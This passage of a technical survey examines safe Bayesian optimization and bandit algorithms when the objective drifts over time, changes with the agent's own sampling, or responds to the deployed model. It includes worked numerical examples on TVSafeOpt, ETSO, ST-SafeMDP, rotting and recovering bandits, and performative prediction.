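In a field that changes over time, frequent sampling reduces uncertainty only up to a point. An agent that samples x = 0 at every step can reduce its standard deviation there before each new reading to 0.13, but no lower. In a fixed field, the standard deviation would be 0.01 after a hundred readings.

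The user has to choose ε, and a wrong choice does not show up in the variance. If the field drifts faster than the model assumes, the model gives old readings too much weight and its confidence band is too narrow.

### A limit on the speed of change

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, add an explicit limit L(t) on how much the value at any point can change between steps t and t + 1. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, does the following at each step:

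1. It computes the current band from the space-time posterior.
2. It takes the interval it kept from the previous step, extends it by L(t − 1) at both ends, and intersects it with the current band.
3. It certifies x′ if some x in the previous safe set satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h.
4. If no point passes, it stops. Otherwise, it samples the possible maximizer or expander with the widest interval, as SafeOpt does.

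Without new information, the lower end at a point now falls by L(t) at every step. In the running example, a single reading gives a lower end of 0.42 at x = 0. The point then stays certified for another 41 steps if L(t) is always 0.01, and for another three steps if it is always 0.1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified point is safe at every step. The user must supply correct values for the spatial Lipschitz constant, the noise scale, a norm bound over space and time, and L(t). The proof also requires seed points that exceed the threshold by at least L(0).

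If the field changes faster than L(t), certificates last too long. Suppose the true value at x = 0 is 0.8 and falls by 0.03 per step, while the user assumed 0.01. The point becomes unsafe after 27 steps but stays certified for 41. Setting L(t) too high can empty the safe set, so exploration has to stop, which is harmless only if the system can be switched off safely.

Time could also serve as a context, like the flying speed in the quadrotor experiments. Li and colleagues point out that the optimality guarantee for contexts requires each context to recur often, which a moment in time never does. Their own optimality guarantee applies only once the field has stopped changing, and it adds the largest possible total change over the run to the safety margin. In the example on the line, where the field starts at 0.5, if the allowance for total change were 0.5, the agent would have no guarantee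 of getting past its seed.

In the first simulation comparing TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt, the safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved one unit away and back every 50 steps. The only seed point was inside the disc at the start but outside it at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still counted the seed as safe at both steps. TVSafeOpt's safe sets lay inside the true region at all three times the paper shows, and its total regret was 77% lower than SafeOpt's.

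In the second simulation, three gas compressors had to meet a changing demand within seven safety limits. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe points than SafeOpt's but covered 40% less of the true safe region, and its total regret was 75% higher. The paper doesn't report how many unsafe points the algorithms actually sampled.

Under the theorem, the safe sets should almost certainly have contained no unsafe points. But the researchers find Lipschitz constants hard to estimate, so they tested a version without the margins for distance and time. It certified points using only the lower end of the interval. The compressor result therefore mostly shows what a space-time kernel achieves without the explicit Lipschitz limit.

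A model of drift can also account for influences that an agent cannot observe. When several agents tune their controllers at once, each one's reward can depend partly on settings it cannot see. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) models the effect of these hidden settings as change over time and predicts it one step ahead. This can work only if the other agents change their settings in a way that the kernel can extrapolate.

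### Detecting abrupt changes

A kernel that assumes gradual change is no use when a drone suddenly has to fly a different route. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, leave time out of the model and check the readings for surprises, which the posterior variance ignores. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), works like this:

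1. It flies a backup controller once and sets the safety threshold somewhat below that controller's score.
2. It runs the practical version of SafeOpt for a fixed number of flights, then keeps using the certified controller with the highest posterior mean.
3. After every flight, it compares the score with the prediction. If the difference is too large, it discards all data except the latest flight, returns to the backup controller and starts again.

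In theory, a difference is too large if

|y_t − μ(x_t)| > c · (σ(x_t) + σ_n),

where c grows slowly with the number of flights since the last reset. For a false-alarm probability of 1% and ten flights, c is about 4.6. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the score has to be off by 0.91 to trigger a reset. Holzapfel and colleagues considered this too insensitive and multiplied the two terms by 3/4 and 1/4, which lowers the limit to 0.46. A controller 0.4 above the safety threshold could still drop just below it without triggering a reset.

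ETSO allows the field to change by any amount at once, but it requires a minimum time between changes and a backup controller that is safe under all conditions. The safety proof also depends mainly on two assumptions, that the trigger detects every relevant change and that the controller in use at that moment doesn't cause a crash. ETSO can only detect a change from a flight under the new conditions, and nothing protects that flight. Li and colleagues object that the trigger may not fire reliably. If changes come too quickly, the agent may also mix data from different conditions or spend most of its flights starting over.

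Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four gains of a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.1, again with β = 2. In the hardest test, they weakened the controller for the drone's tilt partway through the run, after the initial learning phase. They compared ETSO with a SafeOpt agent that stopped exploring after this phase and another that kept exploring:

| Test | SafeOpt, stops exploring | SafeOpt, keeps exploring | ETSO |
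|--|--|--|--|
| Simulation, gains cut to 65% | No crashes | Crashed in 50 of 50 runs | No crashes |
| Real drone, gains cut to 40% | Crashed in 2 of 10 runs | Crashed in 2 of 10 runs | No crashes |

In the simulation, the controllers chosen before the change did not crash after it. The crashes came from exploring further with outdated safety certificates. The hardware result is weaker evidence, because an algorithm that crashes in 20% of runs would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. The researchers also noticed that one flight could affect the next, despite a pause between them.

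In other tests, the drone's route changed. Switching from a figure eight to an hourglass shape made little difference to the scores, and ETSO rightly did not reset. When the new route included changes in altitude, ETSO reset and then found better controllers than SafeOpt.

### A safe place for the next step

SafeMDP lets a rover enter a state only if the rover can return to states it has already certified as safe. If the field changes, those states may no longer be safe when the rover gets back. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) therefore changed the return test in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*. Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, requires some action that leads from the new state to one that will be safe at the next step. It certifies states in advance by subtracting L_t, the most the field can change in one step, for each step ahead.

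In the earlier grid of six squares, the lower end at A was 0.85 and the field could change by up to 0.5 from one square to the next. Suppose it can also change by up to 0.1 per step. The reading at A is then enough to certify the neighbouring square B for three steps but not four, since the lower end at B is 0.85 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05 after three steps and −0.05 after four.

From the states it can enter next, the rover chooses those with a high posterior mean and a wide uncertainty band. A high mean makes a state more likely to stay safe for several steps. But the test covers only one move beyond arrival, so the rover may later have no safe move. If the field changes faster than the rate L_t, the planned state may be unsafe by the time the rover arrives. The paper explicitly excludes hazards that appear suddenly between two steps.

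Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random 20-by-20 grids and on a simulated square kilometre near the Moon's south pole. The lunar rover ran on solar power, so a place was safe if it was bright enough.

| Algorithm | Failures in 100 random grids | Unsafe actions on the Moon |
|--|--|--|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 0 |
| Separate kernels for space and time only | 25 | 14 |
| No model of time | 36 | 17 |
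| Information only, no safety rule | 100 | 55 |
| Random moves | 100 | 47 |

ST-SafeMDP identified only 43% of the safe states on the grids and 24% on the Moon. The second row shows that the model needs the product of the space and time kernels as well as their sum, so that a reading can be informative about nearby places at nearby times in particular.

The theorem doesn't cover these tests, because they used a scaling factor of only 1.4. On the random grids, the values of neighbouring squares typically differ by about 0.5 if the squares are one unit apart, but the algorithm assumed a difference of at most 0.1. The lunar test was also easier than exploring the real Moon would be, because its 200 time steps were linearly interpolated from five images, which turns the sudden arrival of a shadow into gradual dimming.

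### The price in regret

In a fixed field with a smooth enough kernel, an agent can bring its average regret close to zero by sampling for long enough. If the field keeps drifting, the agent generally can't do this, because its measurements go out of date as fast as it can replace them.

For the model with drift rate ε and a squared exponential kernel, Mandl and Kekkonen prove that the average regret over a long run is at most of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The 2016 analysis gave ε^(1/6). The new bound shrinks by a factor of ten if the field drifts 10,000 times more slowly. With a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) and two parameters to tune, the bound is of order ε^0.19.

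Sampling less often has the same effect as faster drift. If ε = 0.01 and the agent samples every tenth step, the drift between samples is 0.096. *Time-varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-constant Evaluation Time* (2020) shows that regret can grow more slowly than the number of samples for some sequences of evaluation times.

Mandl and Kekkonen also prove their bound with a constant scaling factor, whereas earlier proofs needed one that grows over time. In simulations with 10,000 samples, the best constant was about 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and 2.5 for ε = 0.001. The result helps bound regret but does not ensure safety, because the proof allows the band to fail with a fixed probability at every step. These failures add only a little to the average regret, but a safe explorer whose band failed at 1% of steps would expect ten failures in a thousand steps, and any of them could lead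 to a crash.

Iwazaki and Takeno (2024), in *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits*, treat the fields as fixed in advance rather than random. They limit the total change V_T, found by taking the largest change anywhere in the field at each step and adding these up over T steps. With a Matérn kernel, they prove that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order

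T^((2ν+d)/(3ν+d)) · V_T^(ν/(3ν+d)).

For ν = 5/2 and two parameters, this is T^0.74 · V_T^0.26. If V_T stays constant as T grows, the bound still allows the average regret to fall to zero, though more slowly than for a fixed field, where the bound is T^0.64. If the field can change by an amount v at every step, V_T equals vT and the bound becomes v^0.26 · T, so the average regret stays at or above a level of order v^0.26.

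The proof divides the run into blocks and places a new peak in each, at a location unknown to the agent. The blocks are too short for the agent to find the peak reliably, and the peaks are low enough to keep the total change within V_T.

Iwazaki and Takeno's algorithm, R-PERP, matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It restarts elimination at regular intervals and takes its planned samples in random order, which allows a tighter confidence band under drift. The user must know V_T to choose the best interval. An older method applies GP-UCB to a sliding window of recent readings, but its bound grows as T^1.0 · V_T^0.25 in the same example and so guarantees nothing. *Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* (2026) claims that a sliding-window version of GP-UCB achieves the best possible rate in T and V_T on curved spaces. This claim is hard to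 reconcile with the weaker bound in Iwazaki and Takeno's comparison, unless the older analysis was very loose.

None of these regret bounds comes with a safety constraint. An agent that restarts, as R-PERP does, discards its safety certificates along with its old data, so a safe version would need a seed that is still safe at every restart.

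## Fields changed by the agent's own sampling

A field can also change because the agent samples it. A drug loses its effect as the patient builds up tolerance, a listener gets bored with a song, and every test flight wears the drone a little. This change is fastest where the agent samples most.

Suppose a point starts with a value of 1.0, each sample lowers the value by 0.1, and values below 0 are harmful. The agent assumes a fixed field and uses the settings of the running example, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. To keep the sums simple, let every reading equal the true value at that moment. If the agent keeps sampling this point, it calculates the following:

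| Samples taken | Value of the next sample | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Band with valid β_t | Band with β = 2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.42 to 1.56 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.53 to 1.06 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.47 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 11 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 14 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

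After 11 samples, the lower bound is 0.32, but the twelfth sample is −0.1. The wide band had already failed to contain the field after five samples, when the next value was 0.5, below the lower bound of 0.53.

The variance formula includes the number of samples but not their effect on the field. Each new reading lowers the model's variance but makes older readings less accurate. Sampling more often would keep the data fresher if the field changed by itself, but here it also speeds up the change.

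The agent could notice the problem by comparing successive bands, because the bands for a fixed field should always overlap. With the valid β_t, the highest lower end is 0.56, after the third sample, and the upper end doesn't fall below that until the fourteenth sample, after the agent has taken three unsafe samples. With β = 2, which has no guarantee, the bands stop overlapping at the seventh sample, which still has a value of 0.4, so the warning comes in time. The valid band reacts later because a band wide enough to cover all plausible noise also covers much real change. The narrow band would give more false alarms if the readings were noisy.

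The original SafeOpt doesn't make this comparison and would keep certifying the point. A version that uses only the current band would withdraw the certificate after the nineteenth sample, which has a value of −0.8, unless the point belonged to the safe seed.

A kernel that gives less weight to older readings helps only if the number of samples at a point rises with elapsed time. If the agent leaves a point alone for fifty steps, the value there hasn't changed, but the model treats its readings as out of date. If the agent samples the point several times in quick succession, the value may fall faster than the model predicts. A better model has to account for the agent's past samples.

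### Rewards that fall with use

The simplest record of the past is how often the agent has used each option. Researchers study this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward each time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) assumes that rewards never rise. A rested arm loses value only when the agent uses it, like a song that becomes boring, while a restless arm loses value with time, like a news story.

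The RAW-UCB algorithm calculates an upper bound for each arm from its last reading, another from its last two, and so on back to the first. Each bound is the average of the readings plus an allowance for noise, which shrinks as the average includes more readings. If rewards can only fall, older readings can only make the average too high. Each bound therefore holds for the next reward with high probability, and the algorithm can use the lowest. It then chooses the arm whose lowest bound is highest.

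In the depletion example, the average of all 11 readings gives an upper bound of 0.63. The last three readings have an average of 0.10 and a larger noise allowance of 0.25, so their upper bound is 0.35. RAW-UCB would use the lower bound. These figures use one of the settings that the theory permits. RAW-UCB automatically chooses short windows where rewards fall quickly and long ones where they are nearly constant.

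The algorithm's regret is close to the best possible whether the arms are all rested or all restless, and it doesn't need to be told which. Planning is unnecessary in both cases because, even when all the reward functions are known, no policy does better than taking the highest reward available at each step.

This changes if there is one arm of each kind. Take a run of 1,000 steps. The restless arm pays 0.5 for the first 500 steps and then nothing. The rested arm pays 1, and there are two possibilities for what happens later:

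- It stops paying after 500 uses. The best plan is to use the restless arm first and save the rested one for later, for a total of 750. Always taking the higher reward yields only 500.
- It never stops paying. The best plan is to use it all the time, for a total of 1,000.

During the first 500 steps, the agent can't tell which is true. Each step it spends on the restless arm increases its loss by 0.5 if the rested arm lasts and reduces it by 0.5 if it doesn't. The best compromise is to spend 250 steps on the restless arm, which loses 125 in either case. Seznec and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm loses at least an eighth of T, even without noise. The agent can't avoid this loss by collecting more data, because it can only find out how long the rested arm lasts by using it up.

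The assumption that rewards never rise is useful for learning but not for safety. It makes old readings upper bounds on the next value, while a safe explorer needs a lower bound. Even after ten good readings, the eleventh use of an arm could be disastrous. If use could only improve an arm, old readings would be lower bounds, and an agent could keep using any arm it had once found safe.

### Rewards that recover with rest

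A song that has become boring may be enjoyable again after a month. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) models the reward of each arm as an unknown function f_j(z), where z is the number of steps since the agent last used that arm. Using an arm resets its z to 0, and the z of every other arm rises by 1, up to a maximum. The functions f_j stay fixed even though the available rewards change at every step, so the ordinary posterior formulas work again with z as the input.

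The agent now has to plan. Suppose two arms both currently pay 1. The first pays 2 after a step of rest, and the second always pays 1. Using the first arm and then the second yields 2, while the opposite order yields 3.

Every d steps, the algorithm considers all sequences of d choices. The total reward of a sequence is a sum of jointly normal values, so its posterior is also normal, and the agent can calculate its mean and variance. One version of the algorithm picks the sequence with the highest upper confidence bound. The other draws one function per arm from the posterior and picks the sequence with the highest total reward under those functions.

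This approach needs little data. With five arms and ten possible waiting times, the agent has to learn five functions of a single variable, and readings at one waiting time help it estimate the values at similar ones. The regret is at most of order √(KTγ_T log(TK|Z|)), where K is the number of arms and |Z| the number of waiting times. If the agent treated every combination of arm and waiting time as a separate option, the bound would grow with √|Z| instead of √(log |Z|).

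Planning takes much more computation than learning. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder give the number of states in the complete problem as K^|Z|, which is almost ten million in this small example, so they look only d steps ahead. They prove that a long enough lookahead comes close to the best repeating schedule.

The regret bound is an average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, so it suits a fleet of drones better than a single one. It also compares the agent with the best sequence from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count the time the best arms need to recover after the agent has worn them out. This omission is minor here because every arm recovers if the agent leaves it alone.

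### Actions that affect similar actions

Listening to rock songs also reduces interest in songs that are partly rock. Counting uses or waiting times for each song separately misses this. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, describe each action by a vector of features a_t and the user's tastes by an unknown vector θ. The expected reward is

⟨a_t, A_{t−1} θ⟩,

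where the memory matrix A_{t−1} depends on the last m actions. In their model, A_{t−1} is the identity matrix plus the sum of a aᵀ over those actions, raised to some power. A negative power makes repetition less rewarding, and a positive one makes it more rewarding.

Suppose that the features are rock and pop, that the user likes both equally, and that the power is −1. After three pure rock songs, the rewards change as follows:

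| Song | Reward before | Reward after three rock songs |
|--|--|--|
| Pure rock | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Half rock, half pop | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Pure pop | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An agent that always takes the highest immediate reward can fail badly here, even if it knows θ. Clerici and colleagues instead let the agent choose a block of m + L actions, play it through and then update its estimates. The first m actions erase the effect of whatever came before, so the agent can compare blocks fairly, but they may earn little. If rewards lie between −R and R, the loss compared with the best possible sequence is at most 2mR/(m + L) per step, or 0.1R with m = 5 and L = 95.

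Longer blocks reduce this loss, but in the original analysis they also made learning slower. The best compromise gave a regret of order T^(3/4). Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, showed that the same algorithm achieves √T. The older proof had treated the actions in a block as if the agent chose them one after another, although it commits to all of them before seeing any reward. When they treated the block as a single decision, its length no longer multiplied the main term. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. (Their own algorithm adds a "safety bonus", which keeps the estimate for a block optimistic and has nothing to do with avoiding harm.)

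*Bellman-Centric Learning* (Liu and Jia, 2026) drops the blocks and treats the last M actions as a state, as in reinforcement learning. The agent knows exactly how this state changes, because each new action replaces the oldest one. Only θ is unknown, and the agent estimates it with a confidence band, as in an ordinary linear bandit. It then plans ahead using the upper edge of that band.

The agent makes a new plan only when its data have become substantially more informative, which happens about d log T times for d features. Each new plan may start from an unfavourable history, but any two histories become identical after the same M actions, so the cost per change of plan is limited. The total regret is of order

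dRSM + σd√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where S limits the length of θ, R now limits the size of the memory matrix, and σ is the noise scale. Memory therefore adds a cost that hardly grows with the length of the run. Liu and Jia prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

An agent that ignored the linear structure and learned about each history separately would do far worse. The bound the paper lists for a standard method of this kind contains the factor n^(M+1/2), where n is the number of actions. With ten actions and a memory of M = 5, this factor is more than 300,000.

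The improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent knows the memory matrix for every possible history. If only the memory length and the power are unknown, it can try several candidates and gradually drop those that perform poorly, as Clerici and colleagues do. The second assumption, which matters more for safety, is that the effect of any action disappears completely after M steps, so the model does not cover an action that breaks the machine.

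### When the deployed model changes the data

In other cases, people's reactions to a whole policy cause the change. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that influence what they predict. In the standard framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ). The performative risk of θ is its loss on data from D(θ).

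This leads to two notions of a solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model causes. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the data it causes itself.

For example, let θ be the amount of advertising on a website and z the users' average interest, which falls as advertising increases: z = 1 − 0.5θ. The profit is θz − θ²/2. If the operator treats interest as fixed, the best choice is θ = z. Measuring interest and adjusting θ again and again, which amounts to retraining a model, gives this sequence:

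| Deployment | Advertising θ | Interest z | Profit |
|--|--|--|--|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Fifth | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Stable point | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Optimal point | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The third deployment happens to be optimal, but the operator then increases advertising, because this looks profitable with interest at 0.75 and the data don't show that interest would fall in response. At the stable point, the operator sees no reason in the data to change anything, although less advertising would earn more. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

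Retraining converges to a stable point if the data react weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ, β measures how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ how strongly the loss curves. In this example ε = 0.5 and γ = β = 1, so every round halves the distance to the stable point. If interest fell by 1.5 per unit of advertising, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

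This theorem doesn't guarantee that the deployments leading to the stable point are safe. Suppose users leave the site for good once interest falls below 0.6. The stable point is safe, but the second deployment brings interest down to 0.5.

In the basic framework, D(θ) depends only on the current model, so redeploying an old model restores the old data distribution. The performative risk is therefore a fixed field over θ. An algorithm such as SafeOpt could explore it without modification if the user could supply a valid Lipschitz constant or norm bound.

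### Confidence bounds from performative feedback

A deployment reveals more than a single reading. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use the fact that the agent sees the data themselves and knows the loss function. It can therefore calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. The only thing it doesn't know is how far the data would shift if it deployed that other model. If DPR(θ, θ′) is the loss of θ′ on the data caused by θ, then the performative risk of θ′ lies within

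DPR(θ, θ′) ± L_z ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Sampling error comes on top.

In the advertising example, suppose the operator has deployed θ = 0.5 and wants to know what 0.75 would earn. If interest stayed at the level it has measured, the profit would be 0.28. A shift in the data can change this by at most 0.5 · 0.25, or about 0.13, if advertising never exceeds 1. The profit must therefore be between 0.16 and 0.41, and its actual value is 0.19. Without access to the data, the operator would need a Lipschitz constant for the whole profit. This is 1.5 here, which gives a range from −0.13 to 0.63.

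Jagadeesan and colleagues use these intervals to discard models that cannot be optimal, often without deploying anything near them. The regret is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_z ε)^(d/(d+2)),

where d measures how many nearly optimal models there are and is at most the number of parameters. If the model has no effect on the data, only √T remains. For an ordinary algorithm that only sees each model's loss, the second term would remain.

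The algorithm isn't safe, since it draws its first deployment at random from a grid of all models. But the pessimistic end of the same interval could be used to certify safety. If profits below 0.1 were unacceptable, a single deployment at 0.5 would certify advertising levels up to 0.85 as safe, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary Lipschitz test. The guarantee would depend on a valid ε, which the operator can't estimate without deploying several models.

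### Performative reinforcement learning

In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy affects both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. For instance, when a self-driving car becomes more cautious, pedestrians may step out in front of it more often. A stable policy is optimal in the environment it creates, but another policy might do better in the environment that it would create.

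Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, say that earlier algorithms for this setting found only stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a constant amount. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, measures how the total reward changes, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases it. It reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough bonus for random behaviour.

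Two parts of this method conflict with safe exploration. The algorithm keeps the probability of every action, including harmful ones, above a fixed minimum. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, so if one of those states is a crash, no policy can avoid it.

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) relies on a similar assumption. It combines performative effects with an adversary who can replace a fraction of the training data with anything. Its retraining method still converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of that fraction, so reducing the share of corrupted data from 4% to 1% halves the error.

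All these guarantees limit how strongly the environment can respond to a small change in policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what remains without such a limit. A single stable policy may then not exist, so the agent mixes policies, drawing one at random for each episode. In performative prediction, mixing is enough to guarantee stability without any limit on the response. Mandal shows that in reinforcement learning the answer depends on the definition of stability:

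- A mixture is globally stable if no fixed alternative policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture creates.
- It is locally stable if no alternative would look better when each state counts only as often as the deployed policies visit it.

Local stability is always achievable. With ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total reward is 10, and a million deployments reduce the local gap to about 0.4, ignoring constants. But local stability gives no weight to states that the deployed policies never reach. Mandal constructs a chain of states leading to two final states, with permanent rewards of 1 and 0. In this example, a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but every mixture has a global gap above a fixed constant.

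Global stability becomes possible, up to a remaining error, if the transition probabilities vary by at most ε_P between any two policies, even if they change abruptly within that range. With discount factor g, the remaining error is at most of order g ε_P/(1 − g)³. When the agent sees only the trajectories of the policies it deploys, no algorithm can reduce the error below order g ε_P/(1 − g). For g = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these bounds are 9 and 0.09, out of a maximum of 10. The upper bound therefore guarantees very little here, and the smallest achievable error could be anywhere between the two.

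A stable policy can also be unsafe. It may crash regularly and still be stable, as long as no other policy would do better in the environment it has created.

### Making the history part of the state

Uses, waiting times and recent actions all describe the history that an action's reward depends on. The reward changes over time only because this history changes. If f(x, history) is a fixed function, the agent can model it with a Gaussian process, and the confidence bands are valid again under the usual assumptions.

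Including past sampling as an input enlarges the space to explore, and each added dimension multiplies the places where a narrow pit could lie. If the value of a single setting also depends on how often the agent has used it, the field has two dimensions. If it depends on the last four settings as well as the current one, the field has five, and the best possible regret for ν = 5/2 grows as T^0.75, compared with T^0.58 in one dimension. A summary such as a use count therefore helps a lot, provided that it contains everything that affects the value. If it leaves out the temperature of the motor, for example, the variance will again shrink while the predictions get worse.

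A longer history also makes noise harder to average out. The agent could sample a point with a fixed value a hundred times and average the results, but when the value changes with each use, it gets only one sample at each count. It has to predict the value at the sixth use from the first five samples, assuming that the value changes smoothly with the count.

Experimenters often leave the history out, as in the spinal cord and quadcopter experiments.

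### Which safety guarantees survive

The bandit and performative algorithms above aim for low regret or stability, and none certifies an action as safe before taking it. Pollatos and colleagues mention a constrained variant of performative prediction by Yan and Cao (2024). Constraining only the final model would not make earlier deployments safe.

Safe reinforcement learning offers more, because its algorithms already handle actions that change the agent's situation. The histories in the bandit models are states with known transitions, so SafeMDP could in principle explore them. If a point recovers with rest, the agent can pass the return test by waiting. But a use count never goes down, so the agent can't return from a count of 1 to 0, and SafeMDP would never take the first sample.

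ST-SafeMDP, the version for fields that change over time, requires only that some action be safe at the next step. This requirement is always met if the agent can choose to do nothing at any step and doing nothing is harmless. In that case, the agent can sample a point until sampling it again is no longer certified as safe, and then stop. If it must choose one of several arms at every step, it can use them until none is safe.

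ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL can learn unknown dynamics, so they could treat wear as another state variable if the robot can measure it. However, they rely on a reset after every episode, and a reset doesn't undo motor wear. Each episode would therefore start from a slightly different state, which the theorems don't allow for.

A direct certificate is possible if the user knows the most that one use can lower the value. Call this limit w, and let E be a limit on the noise. After a reading y at a point, the next sample there has a value of at least

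y − E − w.

This is LoSBO's rule, except that it accounts for one more use instead of a distance. In the depletion example, with w = 0.1 and E = 0.3, the seventh reading of 0.4 is just high enough to certify the eighth sample. The eighth reading of 0.3 is too low to certify a ninth, so the agent stops. All eight samples were safe, whereas the agent with the fixed-field model continued past zero.

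Averaging helps if the wear is slow. The next value is at least the average of the last k readings, minus the possible error of that average, minus w(k + 1)/2 for the wear since those readings. If the agent allows three standard deviations for error, it has to subtract 0.31 from a single reading when w = 0.01, but only 0.15 from the average of ten. When w = 0.1, averaging two readings is best, and it only reduces the amount subtracted from 0.40 to 0.36.

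The agent can't narrow the band by taking many readings, as SafeOpt does, because sampling damages the point. After the eighth sample, the point's value is 0.2 and the agent can't use it again. If the agent used those samples to find out whether the point was worth using, it can no longer benefit from the answer.

The limit w also has to hold for every use. A battery that delivers steady power until it fails, or a patient who tolerates nine doses and reacts badly to the tenth, would need a w as large as the final drop. Since the agent must subtract w from the first reading, it would certify almost nothing. If the user bases w on the gradual wear before the drop, the agent will issue its last certificate just before the failure.
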